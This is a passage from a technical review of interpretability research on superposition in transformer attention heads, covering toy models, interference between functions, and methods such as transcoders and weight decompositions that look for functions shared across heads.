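where $d_k$ is the head dimension. The signal from a correct match grows in proportion to $d_k$. To keep the noise below the signal, $d_k$ must therefore be at least proportional to $(B/d_{\text{model}})^2 \log m$.

| Arrangement | Targets per head | Total key dimension, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| One head | $m$ | $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2 \log m$ |
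| $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads | $d_{\text{model}}$ | $(m/d_{\text{model}}) \log m$ |

With eight times as many items as residual-stream dimensions, splitting the work among eight heads reduces the required total by a factor of about eight, ignoring constants. Each head excludes most of the targets, so it avoids most of their noise. This reduction applies to a simplified layer that uses the highest score from any head. With a softmax, the advantage is smaller by a factor of about $\log m$.

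When trained, the simplified layers behaved much as predicted. Adler tested 64 to 512 items with vectors of 16 to 64 dimensions. The smallest budget that recovered the relations almost perfectly was about $1.19\, m \log m / d_{\text{model}}$, and this formula explained 94% of the variation. At that budget, the best heads had between 5 and 24 dimensions, with a median of 11.

He then trained a complete transformer layer on a two-step retrieval task with 6,144 of GPT-2's token embeddings, which he kept fixed. With a total key dimension of 256 or more, many runs with a single head failed completely, and the others stayed at about 81% accuracy. Layers with several heads kept improving as the total key dimension grew, and those with enough heads came close to perfect accuracy at 512 dimensions. But eight heads of 8 dimensions each could do worse than fewer, larger heads.

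These results show that superposition lets a head store many more relations than it has dimensions, but storing them all in one head creates more noise than dividing them among several. Adler notes that his argument against a single head applies only to this kind of construction, so a different design might do better. His main construction assigns each relation to exactly one head, unlike attention superposition, in which several heads share a function.

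### When separate dimensions are still better

The toy models also suggest which functions should not share dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features arranged in a pentagon more common, the other four moved away from it. Features that tended to occur together became orthogonal where there was room, even in models that used superposition overall. Features that never occurred together were more likely to interfere, and tended to point in opposite directions when they did.

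In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) report a related pattern in a model with two sets of 100 features. Only features from one set could be active on any input. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Although the note is preliminary and the model has no attention, the result fits Nanda's idea that features from different types of text could share dimensions.

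By the same reasoning, separating a head's functions helps most when they often apply together. Succession and acronyms may be such a pair in the head that Gould and colleagues studied. Two skip-trigrams that almost never apply at the same position could overlap more.

Training may also separate functions when there is enough space. Franco and colleagues analyse a head with two features on the query side and two on the key side. The strongest singular vectors of its QK circuit are already aligned with the first pair of features. If the second pair can change during training, interference makes it orthogonal to the first. However, their target attention pattern already uses orthogonal directions, and their loss penalises interference. With only two features on each side, the features also don't have to share directions. The argument explains why a head might separate a few functions, but it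 doesn't show what a head would do with hundreds.

### Errors that build up over layers

Interference that is harmless in one layer could cause errors in a deep model. *Circuits in Superposition 2* studies how to pack many small MLPs, which it calls circuits, into a larger MLP when only a few circuits are active on any input. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights carry some of that leak back to the active circuits as noise. This noise is the largest error in the construction. It first appears in the second layer, so it can't be seen in toy models with only one layer of computation.

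Controlling this noise sharply reduces capacity. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of circuits that can run through several layers grows only with the square of the width. That can still be far more circuits than would fit if each had its own neurons. The construction keeps neurons from the same circuit completely separate, because they are often active together, and lets neurons from different circuits overlap.

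The analysis covers MLPs without a residual stream or attention, so its limits do not directly apply to heads. A softmax that strongly favours one position could stop many small errors from spreading. But the noise experiment by Menary and colleagues suggests small errors can matter when they occur in every layer, although that noise changed vectors' lengths rather than their directions.

### Looking for tolerated interference in a trained head

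This makes it plausible that a head could keep its functions apart well enough without exact orthogonality, but it does not show that trained language models contain such heads. The toy models had no attention heads, and Adler trained his layers on artificial relations. Neither case involved two unrelated functions in one head of a language model.

Olah and colleagues describe a complication in looking for such a case. When features share dimensions, some of the effective weights between them are noise that training has not removed. These interference weights make predictions worse, or at least do not improve them. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were positive in two training runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In more complicated toy models, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding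 small weights did not separate them.

A small nonzero cross-term between two functions therefore does not prove that they are related, since it could be interference that the model tolerates. Researchers could compare cross-terms with how often the functions apply together. Exact orthogonality predicts cross-terms near zero for every pair. The toy models suggest that cross-terms should be small mainly for functions that often apply together, and can be larger, especially if negative, for functions that rarely do. Unlike the angles between queries, these cross-terms do not depend on the basis.

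## Functions spread over several heads

Orthogonal or nearly orthogonal directions would keep functions separate within a single head. Later components read the sum of what all the heads in a layer write, so two functions could overlap in every head and be separate only in the sum, if the errors in one head cancel the errors in another. Researchers call it attention superposition when several heads share one function and each of those heads also takes part in others.

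### Cancelling one head with another

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced a toy model of this idea. The model had to learn many skip-trigrams that shared an earlier token but needed different predictions. A single head would produce bugs such as "keep … in bay", and the model had too few heads to give each phrase its own head.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) examined a simpler version with two heads and worked out the solution. Applied to the "keep" phrases, it goes like this:

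1. Head 1 attends from the current token to itself and raises the word that would complete the phrase, which is "mind" at "in" and "bay" at "at". It does this whether or not "keep" came earlier.
2. Head 2 attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and writes nothing.
3. If the text does not contain "keep", head 2 attends to the current token instead and subtracts whatever head 1 added.

| Text so far | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
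|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | "mind" +1 | nothing | "mind" +1 |
| "in", without "keep" | "mind" +1 | "mind" −1 | 0 |
| "keep … at" | "bay" +1 | nothing | "bay" +1 |
| "at", without "keep" | "bay" +1 | "bay" −1 | 0 |

The bug disappears because neither head copies anything from "keep". Two heads can handle many phrases this way if all the phrases start with the same word. Head 1 looks like a bad predictor on its own because it promotes "mind" after every "in".

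Anthropic concluded that this was not really superposition, because the two heads had divided the task cleanly between them. The definition of a function used here leads to the same conclusion. One head promotes the completion, and the other cancels it unless "keep" is present. These two rules cover all the phrases, so they count as two functions, one per head, rather than a separate function for each phrase.

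### Two heads that narrow down an answer

Greenspan and Wynroe looked for a case that would force heads to cooperate more closely. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a model with one attention layer reads a sequence of numbers that ends in 0. Two earlier positions contain signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, and the model must output the answer assigned to that pair, regardless of their order. What a head should copy from one signal token depends on the other token, which the head may not be attending to.

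The trained model had two heads with five dimensions each and solved the task perfectly. Each head attended almost entirely to one signal token, chosen by a fixed order of priority. Head 0 attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Head 1 used the order 1, 4, 3, 2. On a sequence containing 3 and 4, the heads did the following:

| | Attends to | Other token cannot be | Raises the answers for |
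|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 and 1, 3 and 3, 3 and 4 |
| Head 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 and 2, 4 and 3, 4 and 4 |

Head 0 would have attended to a 2 if the sequence had contained one, so attention to 3 rules out a 2. The head's OV circuit can therefore leave out the answer for 3 and 2. Each head still leaves three possible answers, but only the answer for 3 and 4 gets a contribution from both.

Greenspan and Wynroe also found that a single head can solve the task if it has at least four dimensions, because it can then store each signal token in its own orthogonal direction. Separate directions inside a head can thus replace cooperation between heads. Yet when the model had two heads with at least four dimensions each, training still tended to produce the arrangement with opposite priorities.

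A commenter on the post doubted that such examples had much to do with superposition in MLPs. In the commenter's view, Anthropic's task divided naturally between two heads, and researchers saw superposition only because they had not thought of that division. They had treated the model as a list of skip-trigrams, which a one-layer attention model is not. An algorithm can fail to match the researcher's categories without relying on nearly orthogonal directions or running more computations than the heads have room for. One of the post's authors largely accepted the criticism but still found some of the behaviour interesting.

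### Five functions in two heads

A later toy model comes closer to superposition in the usual sense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers generated five random "true" heads, each with a sparse attention pattern and a sparse OV circuit, and trained a model to imitate all five with only two heads. The model received the five attention patterns ready-made. It learned a matrix $M$ with two rows and five columns, which mixed the five patterns into two and also mixed the five OV circuits into two:

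$$\hat A^h = \sum_{f=1}^{5} M_{hf} A^f, \qquad \hat W^h = \sum_{g=1}^{5} M_{hg} W^g$$

Write $m_f$ for column $f$ of the matrix, which contains function $f$'s share in each of the two heads. Adding up what the two heads write gives

$$\sum_{h=1}^{2} \hat A^h_{ij}\, \hat W^h = \sum_{f=1}^{5} \sum_{g=1}^{5} (m_f \cdot m_g)\, A^f_{ij}\, W^g$$

The terms with $f = g$ are the five functions. The other terms are interference, in which the model attends according to one function but copies according to another. These cross-terms vanish when the columns are orthogonal, just as cross-terms inside a head vanish when the subspaces are orthogonal. The columns, however, lie in a space whose two axes are the heads.

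With only two functions, the separation can be exact. Take the invented columns $m_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $m_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose dot product is zero:

| Attention from | Copying from | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | Function 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Function 1 | Function 2 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Function 2 | Function 1 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Function 2 | Function 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 |

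Each head computes a faulty mix of the two functions, but the two heads' outputs add up to exactly the right result. Someone who studied only one of the heads would see information moving between the wrong tokens.

Five columns cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. Anthropic reported that the learned columns were arranged very much like the features in the 2022 toy models, where five features formed a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, the cross-term is 0.31 between neighbouring functions and −0.81 between the others. A ReLU after the two heads can remove much of the negative interference, and sparse attention patterns make it rare for two functions to apply at once. Superposition tended not to appear when the OV circuits were dense.

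Unlike real attention heads, the model could use negative weights. In the invented example, head 2's pattern subtracts function 2's attention from function 1's, but a softmax never produces a weight below zero. The model also did not have to produce its patterns from queries and keys. It therefore shows that two heads can hold five functions in superposition under favourable conditions, but not that ordinary heads do so.

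*Gated Attention Blocks* proposes a different kind of attention layer, which removes interference between the outputs of heads in toy models. A commenter described a kind of sharing that this layer would probably miss. If three tasks each require copying twice as much information as one head can carry, heads 1 and 2 could handle the first task, heads 2 and 3 the second, and heads 3 and 1 the third. Each head would use all its dimensions for both of its tasks, so the tasks would not have separate subspaces. This would work as long as the tasks applied at different positions.

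This arrangement fits the definition of attention superposition given above. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses a stricter definition, which requires a group of heads to perform more computations than it has heads, so three tasks in three heads would not qualify. The difference matters for trained language models because it is much easier to show that several heads contribute to a function than that those heads perform more functions than there are heads.

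### Letting features combine heads

Jermyn and colleagues tested the idea on an 18-layer language model in their 2025 update. They used multitoken transcoders, networks trained to predict what an attention layer writes, or the residual stream after the layer, as a sum of contributions from interpretable features. Each feature $f$ has a strength $a_f(x_j)$ at every earlier position, a direction $d_f$ in which it writes, and a weight $\ell_{f,h}$ for each head. Leaving out constant terms, the predicted output is

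$$\sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h \ell_{f,h} A^h_{ij} \Big)\, a_f(x_j)$$

The part in large brackets is the feature's own attention pattern, made by adding and subtracting the patterns of the model's heads. The transcoders had 100,000 features.

For comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, with far more attention between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers said this moderately increased their belief in attention superposition.

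"Moderate" seems right, because part of the gap would appear even without superposition. A feature with a free weight for every head can fit more patterns than a feature with one head, so it should do at least as well. The gap could also come from heads that do nearly the same job. Suppose two induction heads usually attend to the same earlier token but sometimes to different ones. A feature that adds their patterns can cover both heads, while single-head features may need one for each. The number of active features would then double, even if each head were fully interpretable by itself. The drop in interpretability is harder to explain this way and is probably better evidence of superposition.

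In a second experiment, Jermyn and colleagues looked for sharing between layers by training one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. At the same error, it needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for the two layers. They consider this significant evidence of representations that span layers. But they had chosen these layers because both contained clear induction heads. If the values in both layers encode that the token is "cat", a joint autoencoder needs one feature where separate autoencoders need two, so simple duplication would also halve the count.

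### Thousands of small attention units

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces whole attention layers with sets of simpler units. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in each layer, and 64 of them are active at any token. Each unit copies one dimension of information and writes it in one direction. Groups of 64 units share a QK circuit to save parameters, so each layer has 96 separate attention patterns instead of 12.

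To find out which heads a unit came from, they expressed the output of each unit as a combination of the original heads' outputs. They then counted how many heads it took to account for 90% of the unit:

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| More than 3 | about 1/8 |

By this count, half of the units are spread over several heads. The paper's main text gives about 25%, which matches only the share of units that need three or more heads. The count also depends on the threshold, since a unit that gets 88% of its output from one head still counts as spread.

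A unit spread over several heads may be weak evidence of attention superposition. In one of the paper's examples, a unit that performs induction for the word "you" comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, so the unit reflects two heads doing the same recognisable job. It would count as attention superposition only if it also shared those heads with other functions.

He and colleagues also tested whether the units could use the original heads' QK weights. With those weights fixed, the replacement left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3% when it learned its own from scratch. A gap would be expected if some functions needed attention patterns that no single head has. But the difference is small, and a system with more freedom usually fits better.

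### Why one function can become many units

The percentages are also hard to interpret because they count units rather than functions. A unit that writes in a single direction can only make that output stronger or weaker. A head that copies tokens must write different outputs for "cat" and "dog", so one such unit cannot produce both. Reproducing an OV circuit of rank $r$ takes at least $r$ of these units, even if the head follows one simple rule.

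The preference for few active units can increase the number of units further. Suppose a head copies three tokens, and its outputs for them lie in one plane, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Two units, at 0 and 90 degrees, could reproduce all three outputs, but both would have to be active for the middle token. Adding a third unit at 45 degrees lets the method describe each token with one active unit, but it then uses three units for one rule in a two-dimensional space. With thousands of tokens, the same preference can produce thousands of units.

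Induction seems to be split across several units. He et al. list separate induction units for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Jermyn et al. found clusters of induction features that combined the heads in nearly identical ways and differed only in what they copied. Luger et al. criticise this splitting and note that it also affects succession.

If two heads share one induction function, and the method breaks that function into 500 units, all 500 count as spread over two heads. Broad functions therefore affect the percentages far more than narrow ones, and a single function could give a layer a high share of spread units.

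Arithmetic shows the opposite problem, where no unit's function makes sense alone. He and colleagues studied how units in Llama-3.1-8B copy the first number in "36+62=". One unit responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. These could be three functions that the model uses separately, or they could equally be three pieces of one function, "copy the number", which needs several dimensions, like the six-dimensional code that Hu and colleagues found for adding a number.

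Luger and colleagues note that a unit writing in one direction can in principle capture a function shared by several heads, even when it is unclear which heads produced it, because their outputs add up to one net direction. Functions that need more than one direction are a problem for such a unit.

### Breaking up the weights instead

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does not train a replacement for the attention layer. It breaks up the model's own weights. The model is small, with four layers and six heads per layer, each with 128 dimensions. The method works in four steps:

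1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction.
2. A second network estimates how much the model's prediction depends on each piece at each token.
3. The method switches off the unimportant pieces, fully or partly. It tries random combinations, and also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.
4. Training adjusts the pieces so that the predictions survive this, while a penalty keeps the number of important pieces low.

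The third step guards against creating a separate piece for each context, which could happen if the method always switched off all the unimportant pieces together. With this step, such pieces would sometimes be on in the wrong context and spoil the prediction. The finished decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any position.

The decomposition is approximate. When the researchers kept only the pieces with some estimated importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

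The query matrix of a layer contains the query weights of all six heads, stacked on top of each other. A piece of this matrix therefore reads one direction $v_c$ from the residual stream and writes a separate vector $u^h_c$ into the queries of each head $h$. The pieces of the key matrix have the same form. Together they divide a head's unscaled score into a sum over pairs, one query piece $c$ with one key piece $c'$:

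$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u^h_c \cdot R_{i-j}\, u^h_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the current token and the earlier token activate the two pieces. The middle factor measures how well the pieces match in head $h$. It includes the rotation $R_{i-j}$ from rotary position encoding, so the same two pieces can match well at one distance between the tokens and badly at another.

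### Previous-token attention in six heads

The clearest example is in the second of the four layers (layer 1 in the paper's numbering). Head 1 of this layer looks like an ordinary previous-token head and gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less strongly.

Two pieces account for most of this behaviour. Query piece 316 matters at 96.7% of tokens and key piece 329 at 99.8%. Both have their largest weights in head 1 and substantial weights in other heads. They match strongly when the two tokens are close together, and weakly or negatively when they are far apart. When the researchers removed query piece 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

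This is convincing evidence that the pair produces previous-token attention in several heads, but weaker evidence that the heads form a single unit. Removing piece 316 changes the weights of all six heads at once, so the experiment could not show whether one head depends on another.

The method's penalty also favors merging the heads. A query piece that is active at nearly every token gives each head an almost constant query. Since the penalty applies to the number of important pieces, one piece for six heads incurs a smaller penalty than six pieces, even if the heads use their constant queries for different things. The paper describes weights in several heads as only weak evidence of a shared computation, because the method's pieces can span all the heads by default.

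The researchers compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from and found that they overlap about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less, though they stress that the differences from chance are very small. The heads therefore seem to copy somewhat different information about the previous token, perhaps because one head cannot carry it all. This is a looser kind of sharing that needs no cancellation between heads.

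Query piece 316 also takes part in a second behaviour, in which it works with key piece 119 to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Key piece 119 responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Head 4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to closer ones. Head 1 takes part in both behaviours, so in that head they share a query direction and differ only in their keys, instead of each having its own query subspace. However, a single rule such as "attend to recent tokens, and more to punctuation" might cover much of what head 1 does.

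In the boundary behaviour, one query piece and one key piece determine where the heads attend, but the researchers associate at least 17 pieces of the value matrix with what the heads copy. The larger number for copying again reflects the use of rank-1 pieces.

A third behaviour is much more concentrated. Query piece 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matches key pieces for "it" and "there", as in "there is". Almost all of its weight is in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5. The method can therefore find functions that mostly belong to one head, so the wide spread of piece 316 is less likely to be purely an artefact.

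### Pieces inside single heads

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes another way of breaking up weights, which finds known functions inside individual heads. The method links each rank-1 piece of a weight matrix to one feature in the model's activations and uses the piece only when that feature is active. The pieces must reproduce the matrix's direct output, rather than the model's final prediction.

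In the circuit for the sentence about John and Mary, the method recovered a piece of head 3.0 that detects repeated names and a piece of head 5.5 that performs induction. Both feed a piece of head 8.6 that helps steer the model away from the repeated name. The method did not use the labels that earlier researchers gave these heads, so its agreement with them is encouraging. But the labels come from a single task, so the match does not show whether other heads share the same functions on ordinary text.

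Cao and colleagues also compared the two methods on larger models. In one test, a language model saw four texts on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. On an MLP matrix from Gemma-2-2B, their pieces scored 62%, while those from the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* scored 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The test did not cover attention in that model, and Cao and colleagues developed the method that scored higher. The result is still a reason not to assume that the findings about previous-token attention would carry over to a larger model.

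A weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 pieces in infinitely many ways, so whether a function appears to belong to one head or to six can depend on what the decomposition method optimizes for.

### What would count as a confirmed example

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some functions were spread over several heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. The 2025 update, which shares Jermyn and Luger as authors with that paper, had reported significant evidence of attention superposition. The two statements are compatible because a transcoder fitting better when it can combine heads suggests that heads share functions somewhere in a layer, but doesn't identify a particular shared function.

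Luger and colleagues describe two kinds of example that would persuade them. In the first, a behaviour is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a researcher looks at a few heads together. They exclude the heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku decide when to break a line, because each of those heads makes sense alone, even though they produce a complicated result together.

The second kind would be harder to notice. Each head would have an obvious function when it responded strongly, while another function would be spread across the weak responses of many heads. Researchers had found something like this in an MLP, where a feature for Hebrew text did not stand out in any single neuron. A survey of only the examples that each head responds to most strongly would miss such a function.

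None of the cases above clearly meets either standard. The two heads behind the "you" unit are recognisable induction heads. In the previous-token example, average attention alone reveals head 1 and the weaker previous-token attention of its neighbours. Small transformers trained on artificial data, which are not language models, come closer because effective subspace attention recovers clear patterns from heads that look uninterpretable.

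The most promising lead may be a type of feature that Jermyn and colleagues often saw in their transcoders. These features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, much as an edge detector responds to a change between neighbouring points in an image. No single head can produce this pattern, because attention weights cannot be negative. The researchers did not know what the features were for. If the features simply subtract an ordinary previous-token head from a head that attends to the current token, they fail the first standard, because each head makes sense on its own. A confirmed example would need heads whose individual patterns follow no clear rule but whose combined pattern follows one.
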